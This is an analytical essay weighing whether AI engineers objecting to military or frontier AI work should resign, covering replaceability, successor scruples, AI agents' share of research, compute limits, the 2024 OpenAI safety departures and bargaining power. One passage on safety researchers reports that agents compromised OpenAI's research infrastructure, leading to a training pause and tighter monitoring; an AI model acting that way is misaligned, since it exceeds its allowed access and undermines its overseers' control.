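The studies are compatible because they measured losses to different groups. A person can be hard for a team to replace, easier for an institution, and easier still for a field. The value of *L* depends on which of these is being considered.

In the earlier example of a refilled post, the employer lost 6.7 months of work. Now add the effects on other people:

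1. Three close collaborators each produce 10 percent less for 24 months, which is another 7.2 months. The team has lost 13.9 months.
2. Ten other colleagues each produce 2 percent more because they inherit computing time and opportunities. This adds 4.8 months, so the company has lost 9.1.
3. A group at another Pentagon supplier drops a commercial project to work on the same problem and contributes 5 months. The program has lost 4.1 months.
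4. The commercial project has lost those 5 months, so AI development as a whole is still down by 9.1.

These numbers are invented, though a 10 percent fall for close collaborators is within the range found in studies of coauthors and co-inventors. The program's 4.1 months matter to an engineer who objects to military uses, and the 9.1 months matter to one who objects to the pace of AI in general. Neither should use the team's 13.9 months, even though former colleagues would notice that figure most.

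A national program, like a scientific field, includes many competing employers, but outsiders cannot enter it as freely. The newcomers in the life sciences could read the star's papers and apply for public grants. On a classified project, they would need a clearance and an invitation, and they might not know the problem existed. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that insiders are more likely to take over where research needs expensive, specialized equipment, and they leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. Frontier AI development is industrial research that depends on very expensive computing. So if a leading researcher quits, the most likely successor is someone already in the program, who would continue along similar lines.

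Secrecy limits the recovery less than this suggests, because much of the program's technology comes from commercial models. If an outside researcher finds a better way to train Gemini, the classified version can benefit too. A program that had to work without outside knowledge would do worse. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, shows that scientists produced less basic science when the First World War and a later boycott interrupted scientific contact between countries. But researchers in an American program can keep their own results secret and still read everyone else's. A departure most threatens work that exists only inside the program, such as adapting a model to classified data.

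Money can solve some of these problems. Even at the top of the German range, replacing a specialist would cost less than three years' salary, which is little compared with contracts worth up to $200 million. The government's suppliers can offer enough pay to fill a vacancy sooner, and can give the remaining team members raises to discourage them from leaving too. They cannot immediately buy the experience that two people gain from working together for years, although hiring an intact team from a competitor would come close.

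Someone who resigns can also give notice, write down what they know and take calls from their replacement, so in an open workplace a resignation should usually do less damage than a sudden death. In classified work, former colleagues may no longer be able to discuss the project with someone who has lost their clearance. For the program, that is much closer to the sudden losses the economists studied.

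The results also suggest that several people leaving together would harm an employer more than the same number leaving one at a time. Jäger and colleagues estimate that each additional hire costs more when a firm tries to hire more people at once. When one inventor died, coworkers could take over resources and opportunities, and the survivors had other partners. If half of a team resigned in the same week, many of those partners would be gone too, and the employer would need to replace several scarce specialists at once.

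## How replaceable AI researchers are in 2026

AI companies pay very large sums to keep a few leading researchers, which suggests that a company loses a great deal when one of them quits. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do a growing share of everyone's routine work. They make it easier to cover for an ordinary engineer who leaves, but they also raise the output of each person who directs them. Economists have studied the effects of losing particular inventors, but no study seems to have tracked an AI company's output after it lost a particular researcher, so estimates of *L* in frontier AI rest on indirect evidence.

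### The market for leading researchers

Noam Shazeer co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's large language models. He helped build an early chatbot at Google and left when the company was slow to release it. In 2024 Google brought him back through a deal to license technology from his start-up, Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, estimates that Shazeer himself probably gained hundreds of millions of dollars. The $2.7 billion overstates what Google paid for Shazeer alone, since it also got the technology and his co-founder.

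Google has also given some DeepMind researchers stock options that vest sooner than usual, because companies such as Meta were offering enormous pay packages. The German firms in the previous section raised coworkers' pay after losing someone, whereas Google is paying researchers more to keep them. Neither would have much reason to do this if it could hire an equally good replacement at the going rate.

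But a researcher's pay overstates how much work the national program would lose if they left, because companies also pay to keep researchers from joining competitors, some of which supply the Pentagon too.

The number of people who have trained the largest models is hard to establish, because few companies do this work and they guard their methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in autumn 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't learn such methods from published papers, so an employer that needs an experienced person must hire from a rival or train someone itself. Higher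 pay therefore probably does little to increase the supply of specialists in the short run.

People move often within this small group of companies, which does a lot of harm to particular companies but has very little effect on the field. Kahn remembers DeepMind boasting that nobody ever left. By June 2026, David Silver, one of its earliest employees, had gone to found a start-up, and other well-known researchers had joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Barret Zoph left a senior research post at OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 to run enterprise sales, and had left again by June.

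### The departures of Shazeer and Jumper

On 18 June 2026 Shazeer, then co-lead of Gemini, announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI (Southern 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). A day later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Constantin 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Neither man had publicly given a reason when Kahn wrote about them a few days later, and nothing suggests that they left in protest.

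Observers wondered whether Google was dropping out of the leading group. Its shares fell by more than 5 percent the following Monday. Kahn attributes the fall to the news, although stock markets were falling worldwide around that time.

Google's position had weakened before the two men left. In June its best models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax. Google was also releasing frontier models more slowly than Anthropic. Staff described the company as bureaucratic and risk-averse, and Shazeer is believed to have made similar criticisms in an anonymous memo before he left the first time. If Google had continued to slip, people could easily have blamed the departures, although the decline began earlier and may have helped cause them.

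By December Google had released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models, so it did not drop out of the leading group within six months. That counts against the most dramatic predictions. But it doesn't show that Google replaced the two men, for several reasons:

- Shazeer probably did some of the work behind any model that Google released so soon after he left. Six months is a short time for such a loss to show.
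- Google might have done better still if he had stayed.
- Jumper worked mainly on proteins and other scientific uses of AI, so rankings of general-purpose models would barely register his absence.
- OpenAI is a poor comparison group because it gained what Google lost. If Shazeer's move set Google back by one point on some index and lifted OpenAI by one, the gap between them would widen by two, and someone who used the gap to measure Google's loss would double it.

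For the national program, the two moves differ: Shazeer still works for one of its suppliers, while Jumper does not.

### What agents can take over

An employer with a vacancy used to either hire someone or spread the work among colleagues. Now it can also give some of the work to AI agents. METR measures how far this could go with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that pace continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in under ten months.

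The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error of a plausible size would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

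In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents completed the tasks researchers delegated to them without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

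Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and they presumably kept many that they expected agents to fail. It also excludes the work of deciding which tasks to do, so it doesn't show that agents could do 46 percent of the work of a vacant post. OpenAI and METR have measured only individual tasks. To measure replacement directly, a company would have to leave some vacancies to agents, fill others with new employees, and compare the results.

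Agents seem to replace some of the know-how that colleagues share informally. OpenAI's staff used to bring problems with their experiments to other teams' office hours. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding the sessions, and researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels. When an engineer who was good at fixing other people's experiments resigns, colleagues can now ask an agent instead.

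### The people who direct the agents

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This could make a researcher easier or harder to replace, depending on what happens to those agents when the researcher leaves.

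Suppose that an hour of agent work is worth an hour of human work, which is generous to the agents. A team of ten then produces 10 units a day itself and 57 through agents, for a total of 67. One person resigns:

- If the other nine can direct all the agents as well as before, output falls from 67 to 66, or by 1.5 percent.
- If each person can direct only their own, output falls to 9 × 6.7 = 60.3, or by 10 percent.

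For routine work, the smaller loss is more realistic, since a colleague can start another agent with a short instruction. Harder work takes more attention. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. More than two thirds of researchers already ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, which may leave many of them with little attention to spare.

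Estimates of how much agents add to each person's work vary widely. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This implies six people with agents are worth at least ten without, a multiple of about 1.7 or more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a multiple of roughly 10 for Anthropic and reports that the company's staff informally estimate 12.

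Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Algorithms are only one source of that improvement, so she infers that they are advancing two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor must have grown by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, but she calls the estimate very uncertain.

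The more agents increase each researcher's output, the more work is lost while a post is empty. If each researcher with agents does the work of ten people without them, and colleagues cannot take over, a three-month vacancy loses as much work as a 30-month vacancy did before agents existed. The team loses no larger a share of its output than it used to, but someone who thinks the work is harmful cares about the absolute amount, and by that measure a resignation may now matter more.

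### When computing power is the limit

If experiments have to queue for computing power, losing a researcher slows progress less than a count of staff would suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In this model, with computing power fixed, losing 1 percent of labor slows progress by about 0.55 percent. The employer in the earlier example lost 6.7 months of work when an engineer quit, which would set progress back by only about 3.7 months of an average researcher's contribution. The effect per person grows as more people leave. Losing a tenth of the staff slows progress by 5.6 percent, and losing half slows it by 32 percent.

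In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to experiments on those models fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers shifted to other models, and the increase there made up for about 85 percent of the decline. This case involved the loss of a model rather than a researcher, but colleagues would probably take up a departing researcher's share of computing power just as quickly.

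When computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, the loss from a departure depends on how the leaver's ideas compare with the best ones still waiting. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and has a queue of ideas, each worth 80 percent as much as the average experiment. If a researcher responsible for five average experiments leaves and five from the queue replace them, the laboratory loses the value of 5 − 4 = 1 average experiment. If the leaver's ideas were worth three times the average, it loses 15 − 4 = 11. Scarce computing power therefore makes most researchers easier to replace, but makes people with unusually good judgment about what to test relatively more important.

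Analysts disagree about how tightly computing power limits progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its computing power for experiments to keep up with its faster researchers, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. For now, the figure of 0.55 is an assumption to test rather than a measurement from AI laboratories.

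### Four kinds of job

An **ordinary engineer** is the easiest to replace. Many people can do the job, and agents are best at the well-defined tasks that make up much of it. Because agents can do more of the work, employers' demand for engineers may be more elastic. If agents raise the elasticity of demand in the deep labor market from 0.5 to 4, the share of a post lost when someone quits rises from one ninth to one half, since more employers will leave the post empty. But agents do the work, so *L* may be close to zero even though the headcount falls. An unfilled post therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the program has slowed down.

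A **specialist in training large models** has rarer experience, much of it secret, and a company that loses one may have to outbid a rival for a replacement. Agents can already monitor a training run and, more importantly, are starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Agents may also preserve some of what a specialist knows, because their logs record which experiments failed. A specialist's departure probably still means months of lost work, but someone deciding whether to stay for several more years should expect that loss to shrink.

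**Safety researchers** do work that is harder to check automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will eventually work on safety too, but for now more automation creates more to supervise. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks while staff tightened security and expanded monitoring. A company short of people who can do this must either wait longer or resume with weaker checks. If it resumes with weaker checks, the program keeps its speed but loses safety work.

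A **technical leader** decides what everyone else, including the agents, works on. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, and people decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents and scarce computing power raise the stakes of those decisions, so a leader who chooses unusually well has become harder to replace. That doesn't mean every leader has. A deputy may choose just as well, and after eminent life scientists died, outsiders did some of the best work in the scientists' fields.

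### Hiring for classified work

For jobs on classified networks, the pool is smaller still. With rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, and DeepMind is based in London. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of candidates would accept military work, an employer had to approach 1.25 people on average to find one who would accept. If only half of the candidates are citizens, and citizens are as willing as the rest, the average doubles to 2.5. If the employer cannot wait for a clearance and only one candidate in 20 already has one, the average rises to about 20 to 25, depending on how willing people with clearances are.

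These limits do not apply to the engineers who build the commercial models, because the companies can recruit them worldwide. But if someone leaves a job investigating a model's failures on a classified network, the company's thousands of engineers without clearances can do little to help immediately.

Once the government has approved an AI model for a classified network, agents built on it can work there on code and data that most engineers are not allowed to see. One cleared engineer with agents might then do work that previously required several. But someone with a clearance still has to instruct the agents and check their results, so losing the last such person on a project could halt it.

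## What a less scrupulous successor would change

A program can immediately replace someone who leaves with an equally skilled person and still behave differently, because the successor makes different choices. The worse-successor argument depends on this effect, *C*, which effective altruists have debated mainly for jobs at frontier AI companies.

An unusually scrupulous person will probably have a less scrupulous successor, but the gap may be small. Suppose 30 of 100 qualified candidates would refuse to approve a certain military use of AI. If the employer ignores scruples when hiring, the successor has a 30 percent chance of refusing too. If the employer becomes notorious for such work and 20 of those 30 people stop applying, the chance falls to 10 in 80, or 12.5 percent. Employers can lower it further by hiring people who agree with them. 80,000 Hours and Koehler warn that the staff of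 AI companies "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

### How often one person changes the outcome

A successor's scruples matter only if the job involves decisions that call for them, and if superiors let those decisions stand. For a post that the employer refills immediately:

*C* = −(*n* × *d* × *r* × *h* × *t*)

- *n* is the number of decisions a year in which scruples could matter.
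- *d* is the share of those that the successor would make differently.
- *r* is the share of the differing decisions in which the outcome really depends on who holds the post. Superiors can overrule a careful insider, and they can also catch a careless successor's mistake. In both cases the outcome is the same whoever has the job.
- *h* is the average harm that the insider prevents each time.
- *t* is the number of years the insider would otherwise have stayed.

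A contract reviewer at an AI company might check 40 proposed military uses of its models each year. A successor would approve six that the reviewer would block. Superiors would approve two of those six over the reviewer's objections, and would block another even if the successor approved it. The reviewer therefore changes the outcome for three proposals a year. If blocking each of those three prevents 1 unit of harm and the reviewer would have stayed for two more years, *C* is −6.

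An engineer at the same company completes 200 tasks a year to other people's specifications. Only four involve a choice that affects safety, such as how much of a model's activity to record. A successor would choose differently in one of the four, but four times out of five the engineer's manager would make the same final decision whoever held the job. The engineer therefore changes one decision every five years, so *C* is −0.4 over two years.

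| | Contract reviewer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions a year (*n*) | 40 | 4 |
| Share a successor would make differently (*d*) | 15% | 25% |
| Share of those in which the post-holder matters (*r*) | 50% | 20% |
| Outcomes changed a year | 3 | 0.2 |
| *C* over two years, at 1 unit each | −6 | −0.4 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the worse-successor argument fits some jobs much better than others. In the earlier example of a refilled post, the employer lost 6.7 months of an engineer's work. If each month of that work does 2 units of harm, losing it prevents 13.4 units of harm, and the successor's laxity hardly matters. But if the reviewer's work itself does no harm and the successor works just as fast, leaving does harm unless the reviewer's next job and the publicity are together worth more than 6 units.

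"Any lawful use" terms reduce *n*. If the company's reviewer judges four uses a year instead of 40, the reviewer changes 0.3 outcomes a year, not many more than the engineer does. Much of the discretion passes to the government's lawyers and program managers, so a scrupulous person in one of those posts may now have more influence than one at the supplier.

An average can also hide a rare decision that matters more than all the others. Suppose the engineer has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that would do 500 units of harm. A successor would miss it half the time, and superiors would act on one warning in five. By staying, the engineer then prevents an expected 0.01 × 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 units of harm a year, more than twice as much as through all the routine choices. But nobody has good estimates of such small probabilities, and it is easy to pick one that justifies staying.

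Researchers disagree most about *r*, the chance of getting one's way. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a hurry that does not take the danger of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) very seriously, but has ten employees who do. They have little political capital, so the company will reverse any safety measure that takes many resources or makes anyone else's work harder. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially, and sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. One respondent, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost every useful measure affects other people's work, and put the share closer to 0.3 percent.

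### The case for staying

80,000 Hours and Koehler think some jobs at frontier AI companies are among the best for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. These are mainly jobs in safety research, information security, and work on the rules for releasing new models. A safety researcher inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than one outside, and has better access to the people who will apply the results. Defenders of these jobs add that outside research is wasted unless somebody at the company understands it well enough to adopt it.

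This part of the case depends more on skill than on scruples, so losing a good safety researcher counts mainly under *L*, no matter how worried the successor is about AI.

Insiders also learn of problems early. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a lab's safety team, lists being "close to the action" first among the advantages. Critics answer that companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, and that an employee who raises the alarm publicly will probably get only one chance. The employee may wait for evidence that would convince outsiders, and by then it could be too late. Early knowledge is therefore most useful to someone who has senior access and has decided beforehand what would justify speaking up.

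An insider can also influence colleagues. 80,000 Hours and Koehler suggest that employees can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one, though they think that trying to change its behavior often won't work and could backfire. They add that criticism is taken much more seriously when it comes from a high performer, and they recommend spending almost all of one's working time on doing the job well. A safety researcher loses nothing by following this advice, but an engineer who considers the work harmful would have to do more of it, and do it better, before colleagues would listen.

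80,000 Hours has become less optimistic about this kind of influence. Its original review, published in June 2023, listed the possibility of shaping a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as one of three main advantages. 80,000 Hours has since dropped that advantage, and now advises that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. It has also added a disadvantage, that financial and social incentives make it harder to think objectively about the risks. In 2023 it expected many jobs that advance AI capabilities, especially junior ones, to be harmless. It now says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly make the company more successful and speed up progress toward transformative AI. Its overall recommendation, "it's complicated", is the same in both versions.

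In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic despite believing that the technology it builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. His job would be to help write the specification of how its model Claude should behave. Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but says this doesn't settle whether he should work there. As a first approximation, he expects an employee to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one does harm. An employee whose own work pushes in a good direction can be an exception.

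Carlsmith argues that writing the specification matters and that he is especially well placed to do it. He does not claim that a less scrupulous person would otherwise write it. His argument is easier to defend than the worse-successor argument because it requires no guess about the next candidate's character. But far fewer people can use it, since it excludes engineers with strong scruples but ordinary skills.

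Someone with little influence now may hope for more after a promotion. Suppose the engineer stays two more years for a one-in-ten chance at a senior post, which they would hold for three years and use to change 10 outcomes a year. The expected gain is 0.1 × 30 = 3 changed outcomes. On the earlier figures, staying those two years adds 13.4 units of harmful work and prevents 0.4 units of harm. For the plan to do more good than harm, each senior decision would have to prevent more than four times as much harm as a junior one. That is quite plausible for decisions about releasing a dangerous model, but the engineer would also have to hold the same views after the promotion.

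### The case against staying

The main objection is that almost everyone at a frontier company helps it build powerful AI sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare. Critics say this includes safety researchers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, began as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours and Koehler guess that much such research still reduces risk overall, but they call the question very controversial.

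The disagreement is about how much a researcher's presence improves safety compared with extra time to prepare, which no argument about successors can settle. Suppose a researcher's presence raises the chance that AI turns out well by 0.01 percentage points, and each extra month of preparation would raise it by 0.5 points. The researcher's contribution is then worth 0.02 months, or about 15 hours, so staying does good only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than that. People who think companies can make AI safe with methods like today's believe the researcher contributes far more than 0.01 points, while those who expect such methods to fail believe the contribution is close to zero and time is worth more.

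Critics also object that people who argue they would do a job better than their replacement assume they are noticeably better than the next engineer at making AI safe, but no better at making it more powerful. 80,000 Hours and Koehler point out that being offered the job is a reason to think you would do all of it better than the next candidate, including any harmful part.

Pay and loyalty can change an insider's judgment. AI companies often pay in shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years, and some people find this keeps them from leaving when they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Friends at work matter too, since people tend to adopt the views of those around them, even without hearing a good argument. If the contract reviewer changes three outcomes in the first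 year but moves 30 percent closer to the company's view each year, the reviewer will change 2.1 in the second year and about 1.5 in the third. The total over three years is 6.6 instead of 9, and the reviewer may not notice the decline.

Carlsmith recognizes these pressures and describes some precautions. He plans to stay in contact with people who hold other views, and to arrange his finances so he can comfortably afford to leave or see Anthropic's shares fall. He also agreed in advance that he needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, though he will tell its communications staff about other writing he plans on AI. If he can't write as much in public as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

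An insider's presence can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Carlsmith accepts this risk and tried to reduce it by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic. A reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' original review accused effective altruists of having already contributed "massively" to the "safety-washing" of big AI companies, and compared joining one to joining a leading oil company. Alex Turner also criticizes the hope of keeping a "seat at the table". An unknown engineer probably lends a company little respectability, but the respectability a well-known safety researcher lends could outweigh their influence on its decisions.

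One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently. The first reader's suggestion exposes a gap in most versions of the worse-successor argument. They compare an insider with their successor but omit what the insider could do elsewhere, which is part of *A*.

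### Selective departure

So far *C* has covered only the leaver's own decisions. A departure can also weaken the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving an organization) from voice (trying to change it from within). He argued that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines. If the most demanding parents move their children from a public school to a private one, the public school loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

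Selective departure occurs when an organization's most worried members leave first, which makes the remaining staff less worried on average. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, when the skeptics leave a group of believers, the average member becomes more fanatical even if nobody changes their mind.

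Suppose a team of ten rates its worry about a project from 0 to 10. Two people say 9, three say 6 and five say 3, for an average of 5.1. If the two most worried people resign, the average falls to 4.1. If the company replaces them with two people who say 3, it falls to 3.9. Before the resignations, five of the ten rated their worry at 6 or more, enough to block a majority vote. Afterwards only three do, which is too few. Those three are now the most worried members of the team and may be the next to give up. Someone who counts only their own decisions when working out *C* will miss these effects on the rest of the team.

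The arithmetic is sound, but the best-known evidence that groups become more extreme in this way is weak. Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, members believed more strongly and began recruiting after the prophecy failed. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concludes that Martin recanted, her group dissolved, and its efforts to win converts stopped.

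An AI company also differs from a small sect in that its managers decide most things without a vote. If they had already stopped listening to the worried employees, losing those employees lowers the average level of worry but changes few decisions. In that case, the departures are a result of the company's direction, and they cause further harm only to the extent that the people leaving still had influence.

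### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are the obvious case. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. That November the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

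William Saunders, a researcher, left OpenAI early in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of advanced AI remained by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and said people were "sort of individually giving up".

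OpenAI disbanded both of its teams that worked on long-term risks. It dissolved the Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who led the other team, which studied how prepared the world was for advanced AI, said the company was disbanding it and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team, could have looked for another job at OpenAI but left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She gave this account as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company (Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

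These events look like selective departure, but several of the worrying changes came before most of the exits:

- The board had changed months earlier, and Kokotajlo's own concerns about the company's culture began before that.
- The Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power that OpenAI had promised, and this was one of the reasons its members left.
- Staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to Fortune's sources. OpenAI released that model on 13 May, the day before Leike announced his resignation.
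- Campbell learned that her team was closing before she decided to go.

The departures may still have made matters worse. A team that has lost its leaders is easier to dissolve, and the 14 people who left could not object to later decisions. Kokotajlo warned that those who stayed were at risk of groupthink, since the majority's opinion and the staff's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view. But nobody can observe an OpenAI where everyone stayed, and no similar company provides a good comparison. The order of events suggests that the departures were mostly a symptom of a decline in influence that was already under way, and that they probably sped it up.

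OpenAI kept working on safety. Some of the remaining researchers continued similar projects on other teams, and many people still worked on the safety of current models. In May 2024 the company announced a safety and security committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. Two years later it was still willing to pause some training over a security problem. Several prominent AI researchers then thought that fears about advanced AI were exaggerated, and by their standards the company had lost little of value.

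The case also shows that "someone less scrupulous will take the job" is not always true. OpenAI closed both teams, so nobody took over leading them. When a company no longer wants some kind of safety work, a resignation may give it an excuse to abolish the post. Someone in such a post should compare staying with leaving and having no successor, and ask how long the post will survive if they stay.

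### Signs that an insider is making a difference

Insiders have good reason to overestimate their influence, since believing in it allows them to keep a well-paid job. They can check it against things that they or a trusted friend can observe:

- **Changed decisions.** The insider can keep a private log, within the limits of secrecy rules, of each recommendation, what superiors did, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Agreement doesn't count if the company would have done the same thing anyway.
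- **Costs accepted.** A company that delays a release or gives up a contract on someone's advice is taking that person seriously. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good at great commercial cost, so an insider who has only ever won cheap concessions should not assume that they will win expensive ones.
- **Promises kept.** The Superalignment team could compare the computing power it received with the amount it was promised.
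- **Access.** An influential person hears about decisions in time to affect them. Being told afterwards, or moving step by step into a different job, is a bad sign. 80,000 Hours and Koehler have heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs toward other roles.
- **Absences.** If the insider takes a month off and colleagues make the same decisions as usual, a successor probably would too.
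- **Limits set in advance.** The insider can write down what would make them leave and give a copy to someone outside the company. Quietly revising the list after the company crosses a line suggests that the job has changed the insider more than the insider has changed the company.

The log is most informative for people who claim a lot of influence. If the contract reviewer changes an average of three outcomes a year, independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is *e*^−3, or about 5 percent. An empty log after twelve months is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer overestimated their influence. The engineer expects to change only 0.2 outcomes a year, so even if that estimate is right, the chance of an empty log after a year is 82 percent. The engineer's log would have to stay empty for about 15 years to be equally strong evidence against the estimate.

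## How the threat to leave works as bargaining power

A person can influence a program by being willing to leave it, even if they never do. Hirschman argued that voice, or complaining from within, works better when the critic could credibly leave, because managers can safely ignore a critic who is certain to stay. He also saw that people who find it easy to leave may go without complaining. Someone who would rather stay but will go if nothing changes has the most bargaining power.

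People who stay in order to restrain a program can weaken their own threat to leave. An engineer who tells colleagues that quitting would be irresponsible, because the successor would be worse, also signals to management that a resignation is unlikely.

### When an employer gives way

An employer that cares only about costs will concede if:

*p* × *D* > *K*

- *p* is the amount by which a refusal raises the chance that the person leaves.
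- *D* is what the departure would cost the employer.
- *K* is what the concession would cost, including the cost of encouraging other employees to make demands.

Suppose a leading researcher asks a company to drop a military project that would earn it $20 million, and losing the researcher would cost it $60 million. If managers think refusing would raise the chance of a resignation by 50 percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, so they drop the project. If they suspect a bluff and estimate an increase of only 20 points, the expected cost is $12 million, so they refuse. An ordinary engineer whose departure would cost $200,000 couldn't win the same concession even if managers were certain the threat was real. Losing a fully replaceable employee would cost the company nothing, so that employee's threat to leave provides no bargaining power.

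The employer may also have an easier way to keep the person than changing its policy, such as offering a raise. A researcher who objects on principle and would turn down the money therefore has more power over policy than an equally valuable colleague who would accept it.

The employer's loss, *D*, can be much larger than *L*, the work that the national program loses. A leading researcher who might move from Google to OpenAI has a lot of leverage over Google, even though the move would hardly slow the program. The no-difference argument leaves out this leverage because it covers only what happens after someone leaves.

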